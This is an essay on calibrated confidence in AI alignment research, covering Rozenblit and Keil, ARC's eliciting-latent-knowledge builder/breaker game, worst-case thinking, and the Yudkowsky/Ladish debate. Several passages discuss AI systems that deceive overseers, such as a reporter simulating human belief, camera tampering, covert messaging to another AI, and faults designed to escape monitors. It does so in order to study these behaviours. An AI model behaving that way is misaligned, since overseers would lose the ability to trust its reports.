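The defender also relied on real confidence feeling different from self-deception, but that didn't help Mele's Don when he blamed the referees. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related failure that doesn't depend on wishes, the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they taught participants a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and asked them to rate their understanding of 48 items like zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

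Participants claimed less understanding of the items after trying to explain them. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures like cooking pasta, or facts like national capitals. Researchers have since reported this illusion of understanding in experts as well as novices. Rozenblit and Keil also found it most reliably where people could see a mechanism and explain it while looking at it. These findings are awkward for the defender, because a gears-level model is supposed to contain knowledge of how parts produce behaviour.

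One explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, they may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. Someone who gets useful work out of a language model, a system trained to continue text, all day could easily make this mistake about it.

The defender could fairly object that most participants had never tried to explain a zipper before. A researcher who has written out her model step by step has already done what dispels the illusion. Meyers and colleagues (2023) reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining even an unrelated phenomenon can expose the illusion, so the habit of explaining things may make people more realistic in general about how much they understand.

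It would be a mistake to rely on this too heavily, though, because the experiment had an expert's explanation to compare with the participant's own. No expert can give the researcher an explanation of a system that nobody has built. Writing out her model will show her where steps are missing, but not whether a complete set of steps describes the wrong system.

There is less direct evidence about working scientists. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that people's sense of understanding something often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that this happens in science too. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, mentions recent views that scientists' understanding may not be so different from everyone else's, and adds that science somehow works anyway. Shiffrin and colleagues make the stronger claim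 that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, especially when a precise mathematical model predicts the data well. Their evidence is mostly examples, so it shows that the illusion occurs among scientists but not how common it is.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, objected that scientists who try to prove their explanations wrong know that those explanations are provisional. He thinks illusions are easier to uncover with formal models and with preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and methods before collecting the data. Both sides could be right about formal models, because a model that makes precise predictions feels more convincing than a vague one but is also easier to prove wrong, if somebody can run the test.

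### A plan that its supporter rejected

One alignment researcher has described believing in a plan and later deciding it was wrong. While new to the field, they thought a language model on its own was only a simulator, which imitates the writers of its training text without having goals. They thought the danger came from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. They believed a small amount of extra training wouldn't make a simulator dangerous, so people could safely use language models to build superhuman helpers. The researcher believed this firmly enough to present it publicly to people learning about alignment.

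The plan was specific about which part of the training made a system dangerous, which part was harmless, and what would happen if developers used more of either. The researcher later concluded that the flaw was in the plan's idea of "helpers". To do research that people can't do, a system must choose its actions for their expected results, since otherwise it couldn't get around obstacles it had never met. A system able to do the job would therefore have to be directed at goals in some way, however little reinforcement learning was used to train it.

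This was a mistake about conditional credence. The researcher had good reasons to think that the language models of the time had no dangerous goals, but was just as confident about future systems that could do superhuman research. The plan depended on the probability that a system would be safe *given* that it was capable enough to be useful, which could be much lower. Silver made a similar error, but it made him too pessimistic, while the researcher was too hopeful.

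The researcher attributed the mistake to picking up ideas that were popular at the time and trying too hard to learn from the best current technology. Neither is self-deception, and the researcher doesn't mention wanting the plan to be true. The case is better evidence that an honest person can feel sure of a model with a serious gap in it.

The researcher may have been wrong to change their mind. Other people disputed the new argument, and one thought it was probably further from the truth than the old one. Another pointed out that being very good at research might require the ability to pursue goals without any habit of pursuing them at all costs. No experiment had settled the matter. But the researcher had found two conflicting models convincing at different times, and at least one of them was wrong, so their conviction wasn't a reliable guide to which model was right.

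### Mathematics, engineering and alignment

The defender's best reply is that people in some fields are justifiably very confident. The defender thought this was the real difference between "hard" and "soft" sciences, because the hard ones allow strong gears-level models.

Mathematics is the clearest case, since anyone with the training can check a proof line by line, but even there confidence is justified only in what someone has checked. Shiffrin and colleagues mention that in the 1690s someone asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but his explanation for it was wrong and would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the question. He was entitled to be confident in his calculation but not in his explanation.

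Engineers get much of their confidence from testing. The mathematical models for designing aeroplane wings work well, but manufacturers still test each design in a wind tunnel first. An engineer who is sure that a wing will hold has usually already seen something very similar hold.

Some parts of alignment resembled mathematics in 2025 and 2026. A researcher can define an idealised decision-maker and prove that it will or won't allow people to switch it off. If the proof is correct, she can be almost certain of the theorem. But the proof doesn't show whether any real AI system is close enough to her definition for the theorem to apply.

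Other parts resembled engineering. Suppose a team plants a hundred faults in code written by an existing AI system, and its monitoring software catches 93 of them. The team can be fairly confident that the monitor will catch most faults of that kind from that system, but much less confident that it will catch faults that a more capable system has designed to escape notice.

The comparison with wind tunnels fails here. Engineers know a good deal about how airflow over a small model relates to airflow over a full-sized wing, but alignment researchers had no agreed rule for extrapolating from today's AI systems to much more capable ones. They also had a limited understanding of how today's systems worked. In April 2026, Shiffrin and colleagues wrote that the programmers of large language models may understand the rules by which the models learn, but that the models' size and training data make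 it essentially impossible to understand the basis for their output. Researchers who study the inner workings of these models might reasonably call that too pessimistic. Still, a researcher who can't yet say how the parts of an existing system produce its behaviour is in a poor position to claim a gears-level model of its successors.

The defender's claim is quite plausible if it covers only the part of the problem that a model captures. A researcher might be 99% sure of her theorem and 95% sure of her results on current systems, supposing the theorem is correct. If she is only 40% sure that both will carry over to the systems she is worried about, her credence in the whole argument should be about 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%. Even if better proofs and more careful experiments on current systems raised the first two figures to 100%, her credence in the whole argument would rise only to 40%.

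## Following a hypothesis without believing it

The critic in the 2021 exchange claimed to think through exotic hypotheticals all the time. If serious research can work like that, researchers need to be confident only about what follows from an assumption, and can still doubt the assumption itself.

The earlier rule for conditional credences, here with only two claims, keeps these apart:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

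A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that her training method will carry over to much more capable systems. After two years of careful work, she concludes that if it does, there is a 90% chance that people could safely use such a system to check other AI systems. She therefore puts the chance of both at 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, and expects the plan to fail even though she is nearly sure of her inference.

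The formula also separates two kinds of doubt. If a colleague persuades her to halve her credence in A, the product falls to 4.5%, but the 90% and the reasoning behind it don't change. If she finds a gap on page twelve of her argument, she has to lower the 90%. Only the second kind of doubt matters while she is working on page thirteen, and she can leave the first kind until she next reconsiders A.

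People often confuse following a hypothesis with believing it. A speaker on AI risk said that many listeners give up at the first premise of the argument because the chatbot they tried was dumb. The speaker thought this doubt was reasonable, but urged them to judge the first and second premises separately.

This is harder than the formula suggests, because an unlikely supposition usually requires others. For example, the training method might carry over to very capable systems only if they learned in much the same way as today's. The researcher then has to suppose this too, and set aside any belief that conflicts with it. If she adds A to her current picture of the future and changes nothing else, her 90% may be badly wrong even if every step of her reasoning looks sound.

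### Proofs and working hypotheses

Mathematicians reason from claims they reject whenever they prove something by contradiction. To show that no fraction equals the square root of 2, a student supposes that one does and writes it in lowest terms as a/b. Then a² = 2b², so a is even. Writing a as 2c gives b² = 2c², so b is even too, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms. Her disbelief in the fraction doesn't make the steps any harder to follow.

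In 1733 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Saccheri published a long attempt to prove Euclid's parallel postulate by supposing it false. He derived many results that mathematicians now recognise as theorems of non-Euclidean geometry. He never found a real contradiction, and he eventually rejected the supposition because its consequences clashed with his idea of a straight line. He was able to work out those consequences without believing the supposition, though his disbelief probably kept him from seeing that they belonged to a new geometry.

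Working hypotheses are less strict. A mechanic who thinks a car has one of four faults may start by assuming the battery is flat, because that is the quickest to test, even if she thinks there is only a 30% chance of it. She still has to reason properly about what a flat battery would do, or she will learn nothing from the test.

### One round of proposal and counterexample

Some alignment researchers have built a method on this kind of reasoning. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train an AI system and a "breaker" looks for a situation in which the proposal would fail.

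Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences would look good only because they tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to forecast the faked picture. The researchers want to train an additional part, the reporter, to use this information when answering questions like "Is the diamond still there?"

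One round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in hard ones.
2. The breaker supposes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that people use a different one. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space. The people's variables might record whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad.
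3. The builder describes the reporter she hopes to get, a "direct translator". It looks up where the diamond is in the predictor's network and converts this into the people's terms.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In the easy cases people are always right, so both reporters give the same answers and score equally well. If the system replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is there.
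5. The builder may object that the situation is implausible and ask for more detail. If the breaker's story survives, the builder has to propose something else.

Christiano and colleagues don't think a real AI system would reason with one tidy Bayes net, but they require the training method to work even if one did, "regardless of how likely that is". They are confident in step 4, the claim that both reporters would score equally well in such a case. Step 2 only has to be possible, although they also expected realistic systems to do some similar reasoning, which gave them a reason to spend time on the example.

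In the next round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer who checks three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets the answer wrong in training, so training favours the translator. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred. This reporter would do well in training but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

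The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also opened the game to outsiders. Its *ELK prize results* describes a two-month contest that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. ARC sorted the main proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them, and noted how pessimistic each counterexample was. In one counterexample, a reporter might pass hidden information to another AI system through its choice of words. ARC thought this was essentially always possible, so proposals that failed this way received only honourable mentions. Proposals won prizes if defeating them required a substantial further assumption about the world.

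The contestants could do this without agreeing on how AI would develop. The contest is better evidence that people can follow a shared supposition than that doing so leads to solutions. ARC had already considered most of the approaches, and it had a counterexample to every main family of proposals.

The players' beliefs still affect the game because the players judge which stories are plausible. One researcher who had tried to follow the method said they could answer any proposal with the same general worry, that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought a system will learn. They thought the method would suit someone with a clearer sense of what counts as a valid failure story. Two players with very different expectations about AI may never agree on who won a round.

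### Assuming the worst, and assuming something testable

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris compares this approach to cryptography. A cryptographer designing a way to send private messages assumes that somebody is reading everything the two parties send. She doesn't think this is usually true, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper will also work against an occasional one, while the reverse may not hold.

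Alignment researchers sometimes do the same when they design training methods as if nobody will have tools for reading a system's inner workings. They may well expect such tools to exist, but want an alternative in case they aren't good enough. Such an assumption can also help because, as a commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* pointed out, the worst case is often far simpler to reason about than a realistic one.

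Shlegeris's main concern was that people assume the worst for several reasons and mix them up. Someone who assumes that an AI system will find a rare weakness, because it is searching for a way past its overseers, is predicting what is likely to happen. A cryptographer, by contrast, assumes the worst to get a general solution, and can agree that the situation is far-fetched. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits, suggested dividing the subject into when to *believe* that things will go badly and when to *focus* on the possibility that they will.

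Shlegeris admitted that he had confused two of these reasons until shortly before writing the post. An AI system may work against its developers, but the training process doesn't. So if half of the systems that training might produce were safe, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one, even though dangerous ones were possible. His confusion suggests that even careful people can't always keep a working assumption separate from a belief. A researcher who spends her days looking for ways training might fail could easily start to feel that failure is likely.

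Some research agendas rest on an assumption that researchers can test bit by bit. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes one such assumption, called the matching sampling principle. To estimate a neural network's average output over random inputs, a researcher can sample, which means running the network on thousands of inputs and taking the mean, or she can try to calculate the average from the network's weights. The principle states that for any network design and degree of precision, some method of calculating from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design.

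Much of the work is choosing a design and looking for such a method. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center report a method that is more efficient than sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. The principle covers every design, so one design with no such method would refute it. A failed search would be weaker evidence, since the method might exist but be hard to find. Even if the principle is true, it is about random networks, and developers use trained ones. Still, a researcher who gives the principle a 50% chance of being true can learn something about it within months, much sooner than with most hard assumptions.

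### How much belief a theory needs

In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) said that great scientists are comfortable with ambiguity. They "believe the theory enough to go ahead" but doubt it enough to see where it goes wrong. Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, based this on scientists he had known and on biographies, so he had looked mostly at people who succeeded. We don't know how many others had the same mixture of belief and doubt but achieved little.

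Hamming asks for some belief, so his remark doesn't fully support the critic. But "enough to go ahead" could be quite a low credence if the problem is important. Hamming added that Darwin wrote down every piece of evidence against his beliefs because he would otherwise forget it. He then said that most great scientists are completely committed to their *problem*. Someone can be devoted to a problem for decades while changing her mind about the theory every few years.

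Reasoning from a premise one rejects does have a known difficulty. People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. For example, someone who thinks a system is dangerous may say that this argument's conclusion doesn't follow: every system that passes its tests is safe, this system passed its tests, so it is safe. The conclusion does follow from the premises. The same person may accept the argument that all dangerous systems behave oddly and this one behaves oddly, so it is dangerous. That conclusion doesn't follow, because safe systems might behave oddly too.

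So a researcher who doubts A may dismiss a correct consequence of A because it sounds absurd, as Saccheri seems to have done. This partly supports the defender, since the critic's ease with hypotheticals may be less common or less reliable than it feels. But believing A wouldn't remove the bias, because a believer finds A's consequences easier to believe and is more likely to accept a bad argument for them. It would help either researcher to replace the words with letters and check the form of the argument, or to give it to a colleague who hopes for the opposite conclusion. The experiments mostly use short arguments, so we can't tell from them how large the problem is for experts who work on one argument for months.

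### Years instead of an afternoon

Building on a hypothesis for five years is harder than supposing it for an afternoon. In that time experiments fail, colleagues leave for better-paid work, and the researcher has to explain to her family why she is still working on an idea she gives a 10% chance of being right. A defender of the view that this research requires self-deception could accept everything so far and still say that only people with real confidence last that long.

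The philosophers Morton and Paul (2019) give this objection some support in *Grit*. They try to explain why some people persevere with hard goals while others who value the goals just as much give up. Willpower is only part of their explanation. A student who has no trouble making herself work may still leave academia after a string of rejections because she takes them as evidence that she won't succeed. People who persist tend to respond to such evidence in a way that protects their confidence.

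One experiment suggests that a rule can sometimes take the place of confidence. Men usually score higher than women on certain tests of spatial reasoning, but Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker reported that this difference effectively disappeared when they required participants to answer every question. If less confident people were simply skipping questions, they could do better without becoming more confident, as long as something kept them answering. A researcher who has committed herself to finishing a series of experiments has the same kind of rule, though a five-year project is very different from a short test.

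In *Believing In* (2024), Anna Salamon distinguishes predicting that a project will succeed from "believing in" it, which roughly means putting one's resources into it. In her example, Bob is launching a bakery. He may invest deeply and keep going through considerable hardship, yet not be very surprised if it fails. He can give the bakery low odds of success and still say he believes in it.

Salamon learned to keep her targets separate from her predictions by practising for about 20 hours on difficult games, playing to win while knowing she would probably lose. She thinks this was hard at first partly because missing a target hurt her ego. She also describes aiming to finish a difficult email in three hours, although she expects it to take longer, because the target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence.

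Salamon suggests a test for telling this from deception. If a business owner's confident statements would still persuade people who could see exactly how she came to make them, she is inviting them to join a project. Otherwise, she is deceiving someone. A researcher can apply the test to herself by considering whether she could keep going with her 10% estimate written on the wall. Salamon's evidence is her own experience and similar reports from two other people, and she was curious how well the practice would work in teams.

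A researcher who believes in a project still has to predict that working on its assumption for a while will do some good, perhaps by showing that the assumption is false. She might think the work has an 80% chance of doing some good and the assumption has a 10% chance of being true, and she doesn't have to inflate either estimate.

A philosophical account of faith without belief also fits this quite well. *Gritty faith* argues that the reasons for thinking a person can have faith in something without believing it also support understanding faith as grit.

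One alignment researcher who uses a version of the builder-and-breaker method has described working in roughly this state for about ten years. The researcher began by feeling "kind of hopeless" about the project, and later put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, which was high enough to be excited about gambling on it. The researcher also had a strong intuition that the problem ought to be solvable, so some kind of confidence may have helped, but the researcher still put the chance of failure at 50% or more.

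### Whether commitment may change how evidence counts

Morton and Paul attribute persistence only partly to commitment. They think committing to a goal can also change how a person should weigh evidence about whether to abandon it. As Marušić (2022) explains in *No Grit without Freedom*, someone who has committed to a goal should need stronger new evidence than an impartial observer would before she revises her expectation of success. She may demand stronger evidence only within the range of reasonable ways to read the evidence, and she can't reinterpret what she already knew.

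This sounds uncomfortably like what the researcher did when she drifted from 10% to 64% by blaming her experiments for bad results. Morton and Paul would not excuse her, since they say that some people persist through delusional optimism and ought to quit. It is also unclear how much their account could help someone who starts at 10%. *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) describes a disposition to require especially strong evidence before revising an initial *positive* assessment of one's chances, and her initial assessment was not positive.

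Marušić objects that their rule rewards people for not thinking ahead. If the higher standard applies only to evidence a person hasn't yet considered, the less she considers before committing, the more stubborn the rule allows her to be afterwards. He also imagines her talking to a bookmaker who asks why she will succeed where others failed. She can't answer that she has made a commitment, because that isn't evidence.

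His own account depends on how far the outcome is up to the person. He compares a graduate student trying to publish in a leading journal with a gambler playing a slot machine, and supposes that their odds are about the same. It is easy to imagine that the student is reasonable to persist, because her efforts affect whether she publishes, while the gambler can do nothing to affect the result once the coin is in the slot.

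Alignment research contains both cases. Whether A is true, meaning that a method will carry over to very capable systems, is mostly like the slot machine, because a researcher's determination won't change how those systems learn. Whether she finds the gap in her argument or thinks of a better experiment is largely up to her. On Marušić's account, she could reasonably be more hopeful than an observer about finishing the work, but that gives her no reason to raise her credence in A.

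### Working inside an assumption for a fixed time

A researcher can get much of the protection that Morton and Paul describe without changing how she counts evidence. She only has to decide in advance when she will count it:

1. Write down the assumptions and give each a probability. Give the later ones conditional on the earlier ones, and say what result would lower each number. One person who had talked with about 75 fellows on AI safety and governance programmes suggested writing out one's case for why AI is dangerous from a blank page, without looking anything up. The places where the writer gets stuck show which assumptions she has been taking from other people.
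2. Choose a period, say three months, and accept the assumptions as premises for that long. During it, doubts about whether they are true go into a notebook. Doubts about whether the next step follows get dealt with at once.
3. Put contrary evidence in the notebook on the day it turns up, as Darwin did. Favourable evidence goes there too, and neither changes the numbers yet. Anything that would make the work dangerous or plainly pointless ends the period early.
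4. On the chosen date, go through all of it and revise the numbers, preferably with someone who has no stake in the project. Then decide whether to continue.

Christiano and colleagues did something similar to the last step in December 2021, when they wrote that they expected significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Setting a date like that makes it harder to keep a temporary premise indefinitely.

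The researcher must not forget the bad results she records in her notebook. Suppose she records three before the review, each strong enough to halve the odds on A. She may keep working as though A were true until the review, but then she has to take all three into account at once. Her odds fall from 1:9 to 1:72, a credence of about 1.4%.

In a better quarter, she might start with 10% for A and 50% for B given A, so 5% for both. By the review, one mildly unfavourable experiment has lowered A to 8%, but she has closed the gaps in her argument and now gives B 90% if A is true. The probability of both has risen to 0.08 × 0.9, or 7.2%. Her plan looks better even though her assumption looks worse. Whether she should spend another three months on it depends on what success would be worth and what else she could be doing.

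## Assuming that the hard part will turn out well

A researcher who gives her assumption a 10% chance of being true has to accept a 90% chance that it is false. One way to stop worrying about this is to reason that if the assumption is false, humanity is doomed anyway, so she may as well assume it is true. Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, mentions in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024) that Yudkowsky periodically complains about this argument. Yudkowsky thinks some people do something worse by finding reasons why the assumption was never doubtful.

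Part of the argument is sound, and this probably explains why careful people find it tempting.

### Where effort can make a difference

Suppose we measure a project by how many percentage points it adds to the chance that AI turns out well. If A is the researcher's assumption, her project is worth

P(A) × (points added if A is true) + P(not A) × (points added if A is false).

If humanity is doomed whenever A is false, the second half of this is zero. Her work can only matter if A is true, so she is right to design it for that case. If it would then add 20 points, its expected value is 0.1 × 20, or 2 points. She should choose it over a project that adds 1 point for certain, even though it will probably achieve nothing.

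She can sometimes ignore her credence in A and act as though A were certain. Suppose she is choosing between two projects that both need A, and they would add 20 and 30 points if A holds. The second is better whether A has a 10% chance or a 70% chance. But her credence matters if one of the options doesn't need A.

The step from "I should plan for A" to "I should believe A" is unsound. Nothing in the calculation raises the 10%. She has reason to hope that A is true, because things would go terribly if it were false, but that isn't evidence for A. In the terms used earlier, she has a good reason to accept A as a premise but no new reason to believe it.

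This matters in practice when she compares projects. Suppose a more ambitious version of her project would also add 20 points, but needs a second assumption, B, which is independent of A and also 10% likely. The table shows each project's value at her honest credence in A, and its apparent value if she has talked herself into 70%.

| Project | Value with A at 10% | Apparent value with A at 70% |
|---|---|---|
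| Needs A | 2 points | 14 points |
| Needs A and B | 0.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Needs neither | 1 point | 1 point |

With honest numbers, the project that needs both assumptions is worth a fifth as much as the safe one, but the inflated number makes it seem worth more, so she could choose it and give up most of the good she might have done. If she looks only at the first row, 14 points seems so much better than 1 that she may never make the comparison carefully.

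"Doomed anyway" is also usually an exaggeration. The safe project can add a point for certain only if the world still has some chance when A is false. Suppose that chance is 4%, perhaps because governments might slow AI development down, and that the researcher's project would halve it by drawing away people who could have helped with that. Her project is then worth

0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 points,

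and the safe project wins. By rounding 4% down to zero, she has hidden the harm her project could do.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In an April 2022 post, Yudkowsky suggested that people who shared his pessimism should aim to help humanity "die with dignity". Most of the post was serious, although its timing and title made it look like an April Fool's joke. He thought survival was extremely unlikely and that people needed a goal they could reach.

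He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so a project earns one point for doubling the odds. Going from 1:1000 to 2:1000 earns the same as going from 1:1 to 2:1, although the first adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds about 17. Using log odds doesn't change which of two projects is better for a given world, because whichever raises the probability more also raises the log odds more. But with this measure, people can feel that a tiny improvement is worth the effort without pretending that it is large.

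Yudkowsky then considered someone with a clever scheme who wants to act as if it will work, because everyone dies if it doesn't. He had several objections.

The first was that people don't stop at one assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that they would be doomed if it were true, and assume it away as well. They usually don't keep count of their assumptions. After three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, a researcher is planning for a world with a 0.1% chance of being the real one, and it may still feel to her like a single reasonable gamble.

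He also argued that favourable surprises are seldom the ones people hoped for. He expected that in the worlds where humanity survives, people had kept a realistic picture of their situation until something unexpected went right, and could then use it. Suppose there are twenty ways the problem could turn out to be easier than it looks, each 2% likely, and at most one can happen, so there is a 40% chance that one of them does. A researcher who prepares for just one, and would add 20 points if it happened, adds 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 points, in expectation. If she instead built skills that would add 5 points whichever of the twenty happened, she would add 0.4 × 5, or 2 points.

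This depends heavily on how useful general preparation is. If the general skills add only half a point in each case, they are worth 0.2 points and the specialist does better. Yudkowsky didn't show that general preparation works well, and it is hard to see how anyone could show it in advance.

His other objections were about the schemes themselves. He thought that desperate plans usually do harm, partly because their inventors dismiss counterarguments by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, and partly because the plans use up people and money. He also thought that plans in an untested field like alignment are much less likely to work than they seem. If a plan seems to have a 40% chance of working, he wrote, its real chance is 0%. He can't have meant this as a measured rate, since nobody has a record of how such plans turned out. A large discount for optimism seems sensible, but rounding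 every chance down to zero makes it impossible to compare long shots, which a researcher with no better options needs to do.

### Would expected value allow only one such bet?

Yudkowsky conceded that there might be an expected-utility argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, but he said that a person could then make only one such bet ever.

We can check this with the earlier numbers. A project that adds 20 points if n independent assumptions all hold, each with probability p, beats a certain 1 point when

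pⁿ × 20 > 1.

If p is 10%, this holds for one assumption (2 points) but fails for two (0.2 points). A project that needed two such assumptions could at best tie with the safe option, even if its success would take humanity from certain doom to certain survival, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. So Yudkowsky is right when the assumptions are very improbable and there is a decent alternative.

His limit of one assumption doesn't hold in general. The right limit depends on how likely the assumptions are and what the alternatives are worth, and "one" is a rule of thumb for people who don't work these out. If each assumption is 50% likely, a project can need four of them and still be worth 1.25 points. If A is 10% likely and B is 60% likely once A is true, a project that needs both is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 20, or 1.2 points. If the best alternative is worth only 0.1 points, even two independent 10% assumptions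 are acceptable.

"Ever" is also too strong. The probabilities multiply when one plan needs all the assumptions at once. If a researcher spends two years on an assumption with a 10% chance of being true, finds that it is false and starts again on a different one, those are two separate bets, and losing the first doesn't lower the odds of the second.

A MIRI staff member has drawn a related distinction between two kinds of long-shot research. The first will probably fail, but would help in the world as it probably is. The second is more likely to succeed, but would help only if circumstances are more favorable than they seem. The staff member preferred the first kind and thought most of the field was doing the second.

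The two can have the same expected value. A 10% chance of a result that adds 20 points is worth 2 points, and so is a certain result that adds 20 points only if a 10% likely assumption is true. But they feel very different to work on. If the first kind of research fails, the researcher will probably find out. With the second kind, she can publish successful papers for ten years while the assumption they depend on remains only 10% likely. She could easily let those successes raise her confidence in the assumption, although they provide almost no evidence about it.

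### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He accepted that the odds might be terrible and that people should try to improve them. He thought his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's, but he found a slogan about dying demotivating and offered one from the card game Magic: The Gathering.

An "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. Suppose a player has forty cards left in her deck and will lose on her opponent's next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards. Her chance is 5%. She should still play this turn as though one of them is coming, because in the other 95% of cases nothing she does now will help. She can commit fully to this plan while still believing that her chance is 5%.

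Ladish also warned that he wasn't telling people to assume some unlikely scheme would work, though he admitted the slogan might encourage them to. A player has to find a real out before she can play to it, and if she has none, she should spend her time looking for one. He distinguished comfortable improbabilities from things that have to go right in any plan that avoids extinction. It seemed legitimate to him to work on one of the necessary parts, even if the others probably won't work out in time.

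This distinction is useful but can be difficult to apply. Whether something has to go right in *any* successful plan depends on what other plans there are, and a researcher who has spent years on one approach may not be good at thinking of alternatives.

Several commenters made this point in stronger terms. A Magic player knows what is in her deck, so she can count her outs and be certain that she loses without them, while a person working on AI risk can do neither. One commenter worried that people would play to the outs they could think of and carelessly destroy others they hadn't noticed. Another pointed out that one of the outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case ordinary good moves work better than a desperate gamble. Someone else imagined a hundred people playing to a hundred different outs, often working against each other.

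Ladish agreed that finding outs was hard, but he was more worried that people would stop looking for good plans. He mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. A commenter replied that it is much easier to come up with a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so even a few people drawn to reckless plans could outweigh many who were encouraged to make good ones. They disagreed about which kind of person is more common, and neither had any figures.

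MIRI took a position close to both men's in its 2024 strategy update, which said that giving up and piling on optimistic assumptions would both be mistakes. MIRI thought a breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction, and that people who had kept an accurate view of the situation would be better placed to use it.

The same update contains a fairly clear example of the sound form of the argument. MIRI had decided to put policy and communications ahead of research, and to press for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It said that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. Its leaders chose the option they thought best without raising their estimate of its chances. They might have chosen wrongly, and one member of staff dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI had more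 to offer through research over the longer term. But they were disagreeing about which option was better, and neither side had to overstate an option's chances to make its case.

MIRI had also made an optimistic assumption of its own, that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so it began in 2000 aiming to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky concluded that the assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. It was still pessimistic in 2026, when Aaron Scher of MIRI said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* that superintelligent AI built with current methods and understanding would go catastrophically wrong.

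### Nine predictions in a puzzle game

Arnold heard people take the unsound step aloud. He had three fairly young alignment researchers play levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in separate sessions with him. Players normally move around and experiment, but Arnold asked the researchers to write out a complete solution before making any moves, give each step a probability, and try to get it right the first time. If they didn't know how part of a level worked, they had to guess.

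Each of them looked at a hard level and said it seemed impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. They often added that they wouldn't normally have thought the assumption very likely. They still put its probability at about 70%. The plan failed because the assumption was false. They found a second assumption that the level seemed to require, gave that 70% too, and failed again. The same thing happened a third time, except that one of them had by then lowered his estimate to 60% on one attempt.

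That makes nine predictions, all wrong. If eight of them had really been worth 70% and one 60%, and they were independent, the chance of this would have been

0.3⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 0.000026,

or about 3 in 100,000.

The predictions probably weren't independent. Someone who misunderstands a level may make three wrong guesses for the same reason. If we treat each person's three attempts as a single prediction with a 70% chance of being right, the chance of three failures is 0.3³, or 2.7%. This is still rather unlikely, but much weaker evidence than independent failures would be.

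The participants' failure to lower their confidence is more striking than the nine failures. Suppose one of them had started out thinking it equally likely that her guesses about such levels were right 70% of the time or 10% of the time. She should have given her first guess a 40% chance of being right, her second 25% after the first failed, and her third 16% after the second failed. The participants mostly stayed at 70%, which suggests that they chose the number to fit the plan. Arnold thought it was low enough to be deniable and high enough to justify going ahead.

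This evidence is limited because the exercise was informal and involved three people, and Arnold didn't know whether they had ever practised giving probabilities. The two who were new to the game had completed the first couple of levels without much difficulty, and the nine failures don't include those levels. Arnold noted that puzzle game designers make levels counterintuitive on purpose, but thought that real science problems are mostly still harder and less clear.

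Players also know that a puzzle has a solution, so they can validly reason that if nothing works unless their assumption is true, then it is true. Their mistake was to believe that nothing else would work, when they hadn't searched for alternatives as thoroughly as they thought. One reader who plays such games reported that after he has "proved" a level impossible, fewer than 10% of the things he tries in desperation succeed. An alignment researcher who reasons this way could make the same mistake, and could also be wrong to assume that her problem has a solution she can reach in time, since nobody has guaranteed that it does.

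A later group, a mix of younger and more experienced people from AI safety, did better, and several of them were more pessimistic. One made a correct plan on the first attempt. Another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, failed three times after giving each attempt about a 50% chance. At those odds, he had a one in eight chance of failing all three times, so his estimates may have been reasonable. He had expected to be surprised, but his mistakes still surprised him in ways he hadn't foreseen, and he came away doubting whether long-term planning works at all.

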